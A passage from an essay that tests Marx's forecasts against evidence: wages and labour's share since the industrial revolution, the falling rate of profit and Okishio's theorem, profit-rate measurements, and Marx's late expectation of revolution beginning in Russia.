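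Allen also doubts that a surplus of rural labour held wages down. Only 36 per cent of the British workforce was in agriculture in 1801, and poor relief paid men to stay in the villages. Real wages in eighteenth-century Britain were stagnant but among the highest in Europe and Asia.

Some economic historians deny that there was a pause. Gregory Clark has estimated faster wage growth and slower output growth, which would make workers the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen thinks neither of Clark's series improves on the older ones. Nicholas Crafts, who helped produce the output estimates that Allen used, raises a more damaging objection in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their earnings, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little.

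Wages can keep pace with output without making workers better off, because workers do not buy the same things that they make. Suppose a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth at a shilling a yard, earns 50 shillings and spends them on 50 loaves at a shilling each. New machinery raises his output to 150 yards, and his wage rises with it to 75 shillings. If the price of a loaf has gone up to one and a half shillings, he can buy only 50 loaves, as before, although he still gets half of the value of his output. In Crafts's terms, his "product wage" has grown but his "consumption earnings" have not.

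Allen and Crafts disagree less than they seem to. When Allen measured labour's share using each year's own prices, it fell only from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Their remaining disagreement still matters for Marx's prediction. If Allen is right, machinery did shift income from workers to owners for a time. If Crafts is right, the relative reading of the prediction has little support even in the decades that suit it best, and expensive food and slow productivity growth explain the stagnant wages better than Marx's reserve army of the unemployed does.

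### Wages and shares since 1900

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) covers four centuries in Britain and the United States. Output per worker grew throughout. Average real wages grew from 1840 to the 1970s, and manufacturing jobs and output grew with them, apart from slumps. Rising wages led American firms to invent mass production to save labour. Marx had described English farmers responding to higher wages in the same way. In the United States, wages kept rising for about a century as firms adopted labour-saving machinery, so such machinery does not by itself keep workers poor.

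Allen finds only a negligible rise in the average income of American employees since about 1973. British real wages grew through the 1970s and 1980s, then gradually stopped growing. Robots, computers and imports replaced well-paid factory jobs, and many of the new service jobs paid badly. Estimates of American pay that include employers' spending on health insurance and pensions, or that use a different price index, show a larger rise than Allen's, but few show pay keeping up with output.

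Allen attributes both periods of stagnation to a new way of organising the economy displacing an older one, which left the average wage behind. In the industrial revolution, factories competed with hand producers and ruined many of them. Since the 1970s, services have replaced manufacturing. Marx's account fits these transitions better than it fits the long period between them.

The best evidence for the relative reading is the fall in labour's share of income since about 1980. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that labour's share of companies' income fell worldwide from about 64 per cent in 1975 to 59 per cent in 2012. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output at about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated that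 labour's share of all income worldwide fell from nearly 54 per cent in 2004 to a little over 52 per cent in 2024.

These figures depend on how statisticians treat the self-employed, whose income is partly wage and partly profit, and on whether they count the rental value of housing. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020), Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton put the national figures on a common basis and found a clear fall in the United States but little change in the large European economies. Even the full decline in the world figure is a few percentage points over several decades, far less than the drop from 50 to 31 per cent in the example above.

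Data on global poverty are relevant to the harshest version of the thesis, the claim in the *Manifesto* that pauperism grows faster than population and wealth. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line to three dollars a day at 2021 prices. By that measure, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, more than four in ten of the world's population. By 2025 the number had fallen to a little over 800 million, about one in ten, although the population had grown by almost three billion. China accounts for a large part of the fall, and people disagree about how much of the credit belongs to markets and how much to the Chinese state. Many of the poor in 1990 were also peasants, not wage workers. These qualifications don't support the claim in the *Manifesto*, since poverty shrank in the same decades that capitalist production spread to most of Asia.

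Pauperism, which Marx expected to grow, also fell. The English poor law authorities relieved nearly 6 per cent of the population in 1850 and about 2.5 per cent in 1900. Part of this drop occurred because, from the 1870s, many local boards refused to help people outside the workhouse.

### Insecurity and the conditions of work

Insecurity is harder to measure, and Engels did not define it, but unemployment is the closest available measure. Among British trade unionists, unemployment averaged about 5 per cent between the 1850s and 1914, with sharp swings and no upward trend. It then rose to more than a fifth of insured workers in the early 1930s, fell to around 2 per cent in the 1950s and passed 10 per cent in the 1980s. In 2025 British unemployment was again about 5 per cent. The reserve army has grown and shrunk over the business cycle, as Marx predicted, but it has not grown in step with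 wealth.

Losing a job also does less harm to a worker in a rich country than it once did. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, before Engels wrote his objection. Britain followed with pensions in 1908 and with health and unemployment insurance in 1911. Outside the rich countries, a great many people still live with the insecurity Engels described. Around two billion workers, more than half the world's total, have informal jobs, mostly without a contract, sick pay or a pension. That proportion has changed little in recent years, so it is evidence of widespread insecurity more than of growing insecurity.

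Some defenders fall back on Marx's claim that the worker's lot must grow worse "be his payment high or low" and say that his real subject was subjection in the factory. Parts of that argument can be checked. Marx wrote that capital turns a worker's lifetime into working time, but the factory week in Britain has shortened from about sixty hours in the 1860s to fewer than forty. He quoted a medical officer who put the average age at death in Manchester at 38 for the upper middle class and 17 for the labouring class. Deaths of small children largely explain the figure of 17, and British life expectancy at birth has roughly doubled since then. There is no way to measure whether work has become more hateful or bosses more despotic.

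### The scores, and the reading that mattered

| Reading | Trend | Consequence (revolt that ends capitalism) | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wages fall | False | Impossible to score, since the condition was not met | False: British wages began their long rise in the 1840s |
| Workers' share of output falls | Partly true: possibly in Britain before 1850, and in the United States and some other countries since about 1980 | False | False: the British share rose from 1850 to 1900 |
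| Insecurity grows | Partly true: in the slumps of the 1930s and 1980s, but not over the long run in rich countries | False | False: no upward trend in British unemployment between the 1850s and 1914 |

Marx and Engels's case for revolution depended on the first reading. The *Manifesto* argues that the bourgeoisie is unfit to rule because it cannot keep its workers alive, and that workers are ready to rise because they have nothing to lose but their chains. But Marx also wrote that workers whose wages rise can buy clothes and furniture and save a little money, which loosens their "golden chain." He meant that these workers are still exploited, but his description also implies that they have something to lose.

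A falling share of income could also make workers angry, as in Marx's comparison of a house with a palace. But Marx never explained why workers would risk their lives out of envy of a palace while their own houses were getting bigger. Engels's "uncertainty of existence" is a more plausible motive, but a government can reduce that uncertainty with an insurance scheme, without changing private ownership.

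British history gives some support to the link between stagnant wages and revolt. Chartism drew its crowds towards the end of the long pause in wage growth and collapsed when wages had begun to rise. American history since 1973 is evidence against the link. Pay grew far more slowly than output, but workers did not organise in response, and the proportion of employees in a trade union fell from about a quarter to a tenth.

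## The falling rate of profit

Marx expected mechanisation to harm owners as well as workers. In his theory only workers add new value, so when owners spend a growing part of their capital on machines and materials, surplus value grows more slowly than capital and the rate of profit falls. An editorial note in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* traces the argument to a notebook of the *Grundrisse* from February and March 1858. Marx returned to it in January 1862 and again in the 1864–65 draft from which Engels made volume 3 of *Capital*.

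The economist Michael Heinrich (2013) recounts in *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Profit Rate* that economists had treated a long decline in the rate of profit as an established fact since the eighteenth century. Adam Smith attributed it to competition between owners in countries with plenty of capital. David Ricardo argued that a growing population has to farm worse land, which makes grain more expensive, pushes up wages and reduces profits. Marx replied that chemistry could raise harvests, and attributed the fall to machinery instead. The physicist Rafael Sorkin (2017) concludes in *An equation for a time-dependent profit rate* that Marx was apparently trying to explain the fall rather than predict it. Only a fall after the 1860s can therefore count as a successful prediction.

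The fall in the profit rate, though treated as an established fact, was also doubtful. Allen found that the British profit rate doubled in the early nineteenth century. Marx himself had some doubts about the size of the decline. The blog post *Theories of Surplus Value, Part III, Chapter 23* (2019) quotes his passing remark that it "is far smaller than it is said to be".

### The formula and Marx's example

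In symbols, the rate of profit, r, is

r = s/(c + v)

Dividing the top and the bottom by v gives

r = (s/v)/(c/v + 1)

Marx calls s/v the rate of surplus value and uses it to measure how hard owners exploit their workers. The other ratio, c/v, is the organic composition of capital. If s/v stays the same while c/v rises, r must fall.

In chapter 13 of *Capital Vol. III*, Marx imagines 100 workers who receive £100 in wages for a week and produce £100 of surplus value. The rate of surplus value stays at 100 per cent, and only the constant capital changes.

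| Constant capital (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Total capital | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 33.3% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

Total profit can grow while the rate of profit falls. In Marx's example, a workforce grows from two million to three million. Wages and surplus value each grow from 2 million to 3 million, while constant capital grows from 4 million to 15 million. The rate of profit halves, from 33⅓ to 16⅔ per cent, but total profit rises by half. Marx thought that, apart from temporary fluctuations, total profit had to grow in this way as capital accumulated.

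### The counteracting influences

Marx looked at the enormous growth of machinery in the previous thirty years and decided that economists had the wrong puzzle. They needed to explain why the rate of profit had not fallen further and faster. In chapter 14, which is in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, he lists six influences that work against the fall:

- Owners lengthen the working day or speed up the work, which raises s/v.
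- They pay workers less than the usual cost of keeping them. Marx considered this one of the most important checks but left it out of his analysis, because it belonged to the study of competition.
- Machines and materials become cheaper, so their value grows more slowly than their quantity.
- The reserve army supplies cheap labour to new trades, especially luxury trades, that use little machinery. These earn high rates of profit and pull up the average.
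- Foreign trade brings in cheaper food and materials, and capital in the colonies earns more than capital at home.
- Some shareholders, such as those of the railways, accept dividends below the average rate of profit, so their capital does not pull the average down.

This list omits the effect of machinery on s/v, which may be the most powerful influence of all. Machines make the goods that workers buy cheaper, so owners can keep more of the product without cutting real wages, as in Marx's example of 1865. Heinrich points out that this effect is part of the law itself, since the machines that raise c/v also raise s/v. Marx knew this but claimed that the rate of profit would still fall.

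Suppose workers add £200 of value in a week and receive £100 of it in wages, and constant capital is £100, so the rate of profit is 50 per cent. New machines then halve the labour needed to make every article, including those workers buy. The new rate of profit depends on how much of the gain workers get and how much constant capital the new method requires.

| Real wages after the change | Rate if constant capital rises to £150 | Rate if constant capital rises to £300 |
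|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (wages cost £50) | 75% | 43% |
| Up by half (wages cost £75) | 56% | 33% |
| Doubled (wages cost £100) | 40% | 25% |

The organic composition rises in all six cases, but the rate of profit falls in only four. Cheaper machines can be enough to prevent the fall. Marx says in *Capital Vol. III Part II* that the organic composition depends on the price of the means of production as well as on the technique. If real wages have risen by half and machine-builders can make the £300 worth of equipment for £150, the rate of profit is 56 per cent instead of 33.

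### Whether the fall must win in the end

In chapter 15, Marx tried to prove that a rising rate of surplus value (s/v) could slow the fall but not prevent it. Twenty-four workers who each do two hours of surplus labour a day produce 48 hours of it. Two workers on twelve-hour days cannot produce more than 24, "even if they could live on air".

Heinrich objects that this proves only that surplus value shrinks. The capital needed to employ two workers may shrink too, and the rate of profit depends on which shrinks faster. Suppose the twenty-four work eight hours each, of which six cover their wages, and use machines and materials that took 96 hours to make. Their employer's capital is 96 + 144 = 240 hours, and his rate of profit is 48/240, or 20 per cent. If two workers can now turn out the same product, and one hour a day covers each worker's wages, together they do 14 hours of surplus labour.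 The rate is still 20 per cent if the machines and materials took 68 hours to make. In an economy where all labour has become twelve times as productive, 68 hours produces eight and a half times the machines and materials that 96 hours produced before. Marx's argument cannot show whether the two workers would need more or less than that.

Defenders of Marx have a better argument, which starts from all the labour that workers do, not only the surplus part. Even if workers received no wages, the rate of profit could not exceed (v + s)/c. If workers add £200 of value, the rate can be at most 50 per cent when constant capital is £400, and at most 10 per cent when it is £2,000. A reply to Heinrich in Monthly Review (2014) defends the law this way, defining the organic composition as the ratio of "dead labor", the labour already stored in machines and materials, to "living labor". If this ratio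 grows for ever, the rate of profit must eventually fall. But it grows for ever only if owners add machines and materials faster than technical progress makes them cheaper.

In Sorkin's model, owners reinvest all their profit and value their capital by the labour needed to produce it today. If hours worked grow by 1 per cent a year, productivity grows by 2 per cent, and workers always get the same share of what they produce, then at a profit rate of 10 per cent, reinvestment adds 10 per cent a year to capital while rising productivity takes 2 per cent off its value. Capital therefore grows by 8 per cent and surplus value by only 1 per cent, and the profit rate falls. The fall slows as the rate gets lower and stops at 3 per cent, where capital and surplus value both grow by 1 per cent. If owners reinvest only half their profit, it stops at 6 per cent. So Marx's mechanism works for a time in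 this model, but the rate stops falling before it reaches zero as long as hours worked or productivity keep growing.

Marx wrote that the law's effects become pronounced "only under certain circumstances and only after long periods", but he did not say how long. Heinrich argues that evidence can neither prove nor refute such a law, because a past fall does not show that the rate will fall in future, and after a rise the fall may still be to come. The British Marxist Chris Harman complained that some colleagues accepted the law only in a form that deprived it of force, with its "countervailing tendencies" added to the name. Their version describes chapters 13 and 14 more accurately, but it predicts nothing because it leaves open which tendency is stronger.

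### Okishio's theorem

The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a different objection in *Technical Changes and the Rate of Profit* (1961), based on how owners choose which machines to buy. He assumed that owners adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices, and that real wages stay the same. He proved that once all firms have adopted the method and competition has evened out their profit rates, the general rate of profit cannot be lower than before.

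The reasoning is easiest to follow in an economy that produces only corn. A farmer uses 50 quarters of corn as seed and pays ten workers 3 quarters each. He harvests 100 quarters, so his costs are 80, his profit is 20 and his rate of profit is 25 per cent. A new method needs 60 quarters of seed but only five workers for the same harvest. His costs fall to 75, his profit rises to 25 and his rate of profit rises to 33 per cent. The ratio of seed to wages has gone up from 1.7 to 4, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit has risen. The rate could have fallen only if the new method had cost more than 80 quarters, and then no farmer would have used it.

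In an economy with many goods, prices change as firms copy the new method, which makes the proof much harder. Marx thought the first firm's extra profit would vanish when its rivals caught up and the price dropped, leaving every firm with a lower rate of profit. But the lower price also makes seed, machines and the workers' food cheaper, and Okishio showed that this always makes up for the lost revenue.

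In one case in the table above, the rate falls to 43 per cent with unchanged real wages. This does not contradict him, because owners would not adopt the new method. At the old prices, it costs 70p for every pound's worth of output, against 67p for the method it replaces.

Marx's defenders have attacked the theorem's assumptions, including that real wages stay the same. Real wages rose in most industrial countries for a century, and if they rise fast enough the rate of profit can fall. But then higher wages cause the fall, an explanation Marx had called absurd except in unusual cases. The reply also brings two of his forecasts into conflict. If real wages stagnate or fall, as the *Manifesto* predicted, Okishio's theorem applies and profit rates should hold up. A fall in profit rates would most likely be the result of workers becoming better off.

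Anwar Shaikh, a Marxist economist, argued in the 1970s that competition forces firms to adopt methods with lower running costs even when these reduce the return on the capital invested. Suppose one plant costs £100 and produces goods for £80 that sell for £100, a return of 20 per cent. A bigger plant costs £200 and produces the same goods for £65, a return of 17.5 per cent. If the owner of the bigger plant cuts the price to £75, he still makes £10 while his rival loses £5. John Roemer and other economists replied that an owner who cares about his return would not build the bigger plant. His decision depends on how much he fears that a competitor will build one.

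The American economist Andrew Kliman rejects Okishio's theorem. In *Reclaiming Marx's "Capital"* (2007), he argues that Okishio and most other readers of Marx wrongly value a year's inputs and output at the same prices. On his temporal reading, owners pay for inputs at the start of the year and sell output at the end, when higher productivity may have lowered prices.

The corn economy can illustrate this. Suppose a worker's labour adds £5 of value in a year, whatever the size of the harvest. Under the old method, a quarter of corn is then worth £1. In the first year of the new method, farmers buy 60 quarters of seed at £1 each and pay five workers £3 each, a total of £75. The harvest is worth £85, made up of £60 for the seed and £25 of new value. The farmers' profit is £10, a rate of 13 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in Okishio's calculation.

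But if the method then stays the same, the rate of profit rises to 19, 24 and then 27 per cent over the next three harvests, and approaches 33. The rate stays down only if improvements keep coming, so that owners always sell at lower prices than they paid. David Laibman, another American Marxist, argued that an owner deciding whether to invest looks at what machines cost today, and that Okishio's way of measuring is therefore the right one. Heinrich dismisses Kliman's own proof of the law because it assumes wages are zero.

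In a 2001 paper, Okishio himself questioned his assumption of a constant real wage. He argued that if techniques did not change, competition between capitalists would push wages up until no profit remained. This does not support Marx's argument, in which changing techniques drive profits down.

The theorem still holds mathematically, and the temporal reading gives a different result because it measures something else. Mechanisation by itself need not lower the rate of profit, so the forecast can be tested only by measuring whether the rate has fallen.

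### Marx's manuscripts and Engels's edition

Heinrich also doubts that Marx still believed in the law by the end of his life. His evidence comes from MEGA, the complete edition of Marx and Engels's works, which has printed Marx's original drafts alongside the text that Engels published.

Marx's draft of 1864–65 covers the falling rate of profit in one undivided chapter, which Engels split into three. Heinrich says the chapters on the law and on the counteracting influences follow Marx closely. After that, the draft breaks up into notes and unfinished thoughts, which Engels shortened, rearranged and divided into four parts to make chapter 15. He also gave the chapter its title, "Development of the Law's Internal Contradictions". Heinrich thinks these changes made readers believe that Marx had an almost complete theory of crises based on the falling rate of profit. Engels admitted in his preface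 to *Capital Vol. III* that he had not expected the most important sections to give him so much trouble.

Heinrich's *"Capital" after MEGA* (2016) traces the law through Marx's later papers. Marx last mentioned it in a letter to Engels on 30 April 1868, and his letters about the crises of the 1870s do not mention it. In a long manuscript from 1875, he worked through many numerical examples of the relation between the rate of surplus value and the rate of profit. He found that the rate of profit could move in any direction, and noted several times that it could rise while c/v was rising. He also wrote in his own copy of volume 1 that when a capital grows in a way that changes its quality, "the rate of profit on the larger capital rises at the same time", a note that Engels later printed as a footnote. Heinrich takes the change in quality to mean a higher c/v.

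Several Marxists replied to Heinrich. One reply, on MR Online, sums up his case in four claims: the law is indeterminate, nobody has proved it empirically, Engels distorted it, and Marx came to doubt it. *Michael Heinrich, Marx's law and crisis theory* (Roberts, 2013) also argues against him. Defenders of the law say that Marx set it out in three successive manuscripts before Engels edited anything, and that Marx's silence about it in his letters doesn't mean he retracted it.

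They are right about Engels, at least on the law, since Heinrich accepts that the first two chapters are faithful. His criticism is stronger against chapter 15, and so against the idea that Marx traced crises to the falling rate of profit. The footnote is also weaker evidence than he claims, because it compares a larger and a smaller capital in the same branch of business, and a big firm can earn more than its small rivals while the average rate falls. His best evidence is the manuscript of 1875, in which Marx worked through many cases and saw the rate of profit rise as well as fall. That gave Marx reason to doubt his proof, even if he never said so.

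### Measurements

Economists who measure the rate of profit have to replace Marx's categories with ones for which statistics exist. Most count the stock of machines and buildings as capital, and output minus wages and depreciation as profit.

In *Is There a Tendency for the Rate of Profit to Fall?* (2013), Deepankar Basu and Panayiotis Manolakos studied the rate of profit in the United States from 1948 to 2007. They found that it moved much like a random walk, a series in which past movements don't help predict the next one, with long waves up and down. When they held several of Marx's counteracting influences constant, they estimated a decline of about 0.3 per cent a year. At that pace, a rate of 20 per cent would fall to about 17 by the end of the period and take some 230 years to halve. This is good evidence for a tendency in Marx's sense but weaker evidence for his forecast, because the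 influences they held constant were at work in the real economy.

In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (2022), Basu, Julio Huato, Jesús Lara Jauregui and Evan Wasner combined national figures into a single world profit rate, without removing any counteracting influences. The rate fell strongly from 1960 to 1980 and more slowly afterwards. They found that the decline came from a fall in output per unit of capital, not from a change in the share of profit in output. This is roughly what Marx's theory implies, and it is the strongest result in his favour.

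López-Espejo (2025), in *La ley del descenso tendencial de la tasa de ganancia*, measured the rate of profit in Spain from 1960 to 2024. He used the total stock of fixed capital for c, employees' pay for v, and gross domestic product minus pay and depreciation for s, all adjusted for inflation. He concluded that the data confirm the law.

| Year | c/v | s/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 6.84 | 1.07 | 13.6% |
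| 1966 | 5.28 | 1.17 | 18.6% |
| 1974 | 4.38 | 0.87 | 16.3% |
| 1988 | 5.45 | 0.94 | 14.5% |
| 2013 | 7.76 | 0.84 | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 6.63 | 0.75 | 9.8% |

The Spanish rate of profit fell between 1960 and 2024, but not for the reason Marx gave. The organic composition of capital (c/v) was slightly lower in 2024 than in 1960, and if the rate of surplus value (s/v) had stayed at 1.07, the rate of profit would have risen a little, to 14 per cent. It fell because s/v fell, which Marx's theory does not predict. His explanation does fit the period from 1974 to 2013, when s/v hardly changed, c/v rose by more than three-quarters and the rate of profit dropped from 16 to 10 per cent. López-Espejo fits a straight line to all 65 years and finds a rising c/v, but c/v fell until 1974, rose until 2013 and has fallen since.

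He attributes the decline in s/v to owners taking more of their income through rents, mortgages and other debts, which he says s/v does not capture. But rents are part of gross domestic product and not part of pay, so his formula already counts them as surplus value. A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that many of Spain's small farmers left the land for jobs after 1960. The formula counts self-employed income as surplus value, so s/v fell as wages replaced some of that income.

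A longer record points the other way. For *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (2019), Òscar Jordà, Katharina Knoll, Dmitry Kuvshinov and colleagues collected returns on shares, housing, bonds and short-term government debt in sixteen rich countries. Shares and housing each averaged about 7 per cent a year after inflation. These returns swung widely around the world wars but had no long decline. Unlike the other studies, this one covers most of the time since Marx wrote. But it measures what investors earned at market prices, including gains from rising prices, and a large part of the wealth is houses, which do not employ anybody. It is therefore only indirect evidence about Marx's rate of profit, s/(c + v).

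### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what belongs in the formula. Flamant (2018), in *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy*, notes that economists can calculate the rate in prices or in labour values, and can count wages as part of capital, as Marx did, or leave them out, as is usual today. Leaving wages out of López-Espejo's figures raises the Spanish rate from 13.6 to 15.6 per cent in 1960 and from 9.8 to 11.3 per cent in 2024, so the rate still falls over the period. Counting housing or public works as capital makes a bigger difference, because they bring in little or no profit.

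The valuation of capital matters more. A machine bought for £100 may cost £200 to replace after years of inflation. If it earns £20, the rate of profit is 20 per cent on its original cost and 10 per cent on its replacement cost. In *The Failure of Capitalist Production* (2011), Kliman valued the capital of American corporations at original cost and found no lasting recovery in the rate of profit after the early 1980s. Economists who use replacement cost generally find a partial recovery. Inflation explains much of the gap. In the 1970s it raised profits relative to the original cost of old machines. As inflation slowed, this effect faded, which lowered Kliman's rate even where production had not changed.

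López-Espejo avoids this problem by measuring the capital stock at constant prices, but this creates another. A machine then keeps the same value however cheap it becomes relative to other goods, so his rate cannot reflect this cheapening, which Marx counted among the influences that counteract the fall in the rate of profit.

The choice of starting date can determine whether the rate of profit appears to fall. In the Spanish series, the rate almost halved between its peak in 1966 and 2024, but it rose slightly between 1993 and 2004, from 11.8 to 12.1 per cent, and again between 2012 and 2024. Many of the best-known series begin soon after the Second World War, although Marx's theory gives no reason to start there. Profit rates were unusually high in several countries at that time, and a series that begins at a high point is likely to fall.

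### Profit rates and the end of capitalism

Marx's prediction that the rate of profit would fall was partly true. The rate fell in the world as a whole after 1960, in Spain, and in the United States for part of the post-war period. It did not fall everywhere or all the time, and returns since 1870 show no downward trend. The timing can't be scored because Marx gave no date or speed for the fall.

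Marx claimed less about the consequences of a falling rate of profit than his followers often assume. In chapter 15 of *Capital Vol. III Part III* he says that it makes it harder for new owners to start businesses, speeds up the takeover of small firms by large ones, and leads to overproduction, speculation and crises. He describes crises as "momentary and forcible solutions" that restore the balance for a while. A slump does this by destroying the value of capital. If a factory that cost £1,000 earns £50 a year, its owner makes 5 per cent. If he goes bankrupt and a rival buys it for £400, the rival makes 12.5 per cent on the same profit. Marx is describing how capitalism recovers, although he adds that each recovery brings back the same barriers on a larger scale.

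The chapter's one sentence about collapse concerns the centralisation of capital in fewer hands, not the falling rate of profit itself. Marx writes that this process would soon bring capitalist production down if other tendencies did not work against it. Engels replaced Marx's vaguer *Klappen* with *Zusammenbruch* ("collapse"). Grossman (1929), in *Law of the Accumulation and Breakdown*, nevertheless built a theory of capitalism's breakdown on this part of the book.

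The forecast has some support if it means only that low profits bring crises. The world rate of profit fell most sharply before and during the slumps of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, and the rich countries' economies have grown more slowly since. But private ownership spread after the steepest part of the fall, so the forecast is false if it means that falling profits bring capitalism closer to its end. China began to admit private business in the late 1970s, and the Soviet Union and its allies abandoned central planning around 1990. Western European governments sold state industries to private shareholders. British and American governments also weakened the trade unions, which helped to raise profits at the expense of wages. Marx had listed influences that counteract the fall in profits, but his conclusion did not take into account that owners and governments would react to low profits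 by strengthening them.

Marx also never explained who would end capitalism because of a low rate of profit. In one of his examples, the rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent while the capital grows from 1,000 to 4,000, so the owner's income doubles from 500 to 1,000. The lower rate gives him no reason to give up his business and his workers no reason to revolt.

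## Revolution first in the most industrial countries

Marx and Engels also predicted that workers would take power first in the most industrial countries, but no workers' revolution in a leading industrial country has lasted. Late in life Marx came to expect revolution to break out first in Russia, so there are two forecasts to assess.

### The forecast and what it rested on

Engels stated the forecast most fully in *The Principles of Communism*, a draft programme for the Communist League written in autumn 1847 and first published by Bernstein in 1914. He argued that the revolution could not happen in one country alone, because the world market had tied the industrial nations together and owners and workers had become the decisive classes in all of them. The revolution would come "simultaneously in all civilized countries", meaning at least England, America, France and Germany. He expected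 it to go fastest in England, which had the most industry and wealth, and slowest in Germany.

Marx and Engels soon changed their view of which industrial countries would have revolutions first. The *Manifesto* already focused on Germany, and by 1850 they expected revolution on the Continent before it came to England. Until the 1870s, though, they expected the industrial countries to lead and the rest of the world to follow.

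In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx warned German readers who thought their workers were better off than England's that the book was about them too. He wrote that the more industrial country shows the less industrial one "the image of its own future", and that no society can skip phases of its development. The sentence about the more industrial country concerns economic development and does not mention revolution. But if capitalism creates the conditions for its own overthrow as it grows, the country where it is most developed should reach them first.

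Industry mattered to the theory partly because it could produce abundance. Engels argued that nobody could have abolished private property earlier, because while there is too little for everyone, one class will rule and another will go short. Suppose a hundred people need a sack of grain each and can grow 110 if they all farm. Only about nine of them can then leave the fields to govern, study or own land. Engels thought that steam-driven industry could soon multiply output without limit and end the need for a ruling class. In a manuscript of 1845–46, now known as *The German Ideology*, he and Marx wrote that without such growth a revolution would only spread want to everybody, and the old struggle over necessities would begin again.

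The theory also required wage workers to be a majority. Engels expected the revolution to begin by setting up a democratic constitution. In England, where he thought workers were already most of the people, this would give them power directly. In France and Germany, they would have to rule with the support of small peasants and shopkeepers, whom big industry was ruining. He said this might take a second struggle.

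Large-scale production made common ownership practical. A cotton mill already runs on one plan and employs hundreds of people, so society can take it over without changing how it works. A peasant farm belongs to a single family and provides its living. To run millions of these farms together, a government would first have to merge them, probably against their owners' wishes.

### Marx turns to Russia

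In April 1877 Russia went to war with Turkey, and its army suffered several defeats that summer. In *Marx to Friedrich Adolph Sorge*, a letter of 27 September to a comrade in New Jersey, Marx wrote that the Turks had brought forward an upheaval in Russia by years. He thought it would start with "some playing at constitutionalism" and then turn serious. He expected that he and Sorge would live to see it if nature was kind. "This time the revolution will begin in the East", he wrote, and he called the political crisis in France secondary. Russia won the war a few months later, and the tsar stayed in power.

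Anderson (2025), in *Marx on Communal Villages as Loci of Revolution, in 19th C. Russia*, quotes a recently discovered letter of May 1879 in which Marx told the French socialist Jules Guesde that he expected the revolution to begin in Russia and spread to Austria and Germany, where he considered a violent upheaval a historical necessity. He thought French workers needed to have a party ready by then. England, he wrote, had more than enough industry for the change but lacked a driving spirit, which only events on the Continent could supply. Marx blamed this partly on the British Empire, since English workers shared a little in its domination of the world market or, worse, imagined that they did.

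None of these letters explains how a mostly peasant country could become communist. Marx's answer was the village commune. In much of Russia, the commune owned the ploughland and periodically redistributed it among households, which each farmed their own strips. Many Russian socialists, known as Populists, hoped to build socialism on this custom without passing through capitalism.

Late in 1877 Marx drafted, but never sent, a reply to a Russian critic, the *Letter from Marx to Editor of the Otecestvenniye Zapisky*. *Capital* describes how English landowners drove peasants off the land, and the critic had taken this as a path that every country must follow. Marx objected that he had described western Europe and had not proposed a general path "imposed by fate upon every people". He pointed out that ancient Rome had also separated its free peasants from their land, which led to slavery and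 an idle mob instead of wage labour. He thought that if Russia continued on the course it had taken since 1861, when the tsar freed the serfs, it would lose "the finest chance ever offered by history to a nation".

In February 1881, Vera Zasulich, a Russian revolutionary living in Geneva, asked Marx whether every country had to pass through all the phases of capitalism. She wrote in *Letter from Vera Zasulich to Marx* that if the commune was doomed, Russian socialists could only guess how many centuries it would take to catch up with the West. Russians who called themselves Marxists were telling her that it was doomed, because "Marx said so."

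Marx wrote several drafts, the first about 4,500 words long, before he sent a reply of barely a page. The drafts, printed with the *Letter to Vera Zasulich, March 8, 1881*, give his reasons for thinking the commune might survive. Communal land had disappeared in western Europe long before modern industry. The Russian commune existed alongside modern industry and could take over its machines, just as Russia had acquired railways and banks in a few years without inventing them. The flat land suited large machines, and peasants already mowed shared meadows together. But taxes, moneylenders and merchants were ruining the villages, and each village was cut off from the others. Marx concluded, "To save the Russian commune, there must be a Russian Revolution."

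Marx left all this out of *The reply to Zasulich*. In it, he wrote only that he had expressly limited the "historical inevitability" of the process to western Europe, and that he had become convinced that the commune was "the fulcrum for social regeneration in Russia", provided the influences harming it were first removed.

He and Engels set another condition in January 1882, in their preface to a Russian edition of the *Manifesto of the Communist Party*. They wrote that Russian common ownership could be the starting point for communism if a Russian revolution became "the signal for a proletarian revolution in the West" and the two revolutions complemented each other.

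### How far the forecast changed

Scholars disagree about how much Marx had changed his mind. According to Anderson, Teodor Shanin argued in *Late Marx and the Russian Road* (1983) that Marx broke with his earlier thinking after about 1869. Haruki Wada, a Japanese historian who contributed to the same book, went further and concluded that Engels wrote the 1882 preface and Marx only signed it. He noted that the surviving draft is in Engels's handwriting and that Marx was ill at the time. If Wada is right, the condition about the West may have been Engels's, and Marx may have thought that Russia could manage without it.

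Anderson also sees a large change, since Russia had been the stronghold of reaction in Marx's writings of the 1850s and was now the likely starting point of a European revolution. But he rejects Wada's theory about the preface, because he knows of no joint work in which Marx was not the senior author and because Engels wrote nothing like the preface after Marx's death. In an earlier article he complained that some essays in Shanin's book had obscured the point that Russia's revolution depended on one in the West.

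Derek Sayer and Philip Corrigan argued in Shanin's book that Marx's views did not change greatly, and that the late texts only clarify how people should have read *Capital* all along. The Brazilian economist Guilherme Nunes Pires stresses that Marx still required a workers' revolution in the West and the most advanced techniques in the villages. The historian Gareth Stedman Jones gives Marx's last years less weight. Wapeemukwa criticises him for this in *The Late Marx's Revolutionary Roads*, a review of Anderson's latest book.

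The dates count against Sayer and Corrigan's reading. The passage Marx quoted to Zasulich, about the other countries of western Europe following England, is from the French edition of *Capital*, published between 1872 and 1875, and is not in the German edition of 1867. Marx narrowed his claim after the first edition and then presented the narrower version as what he had always meant.

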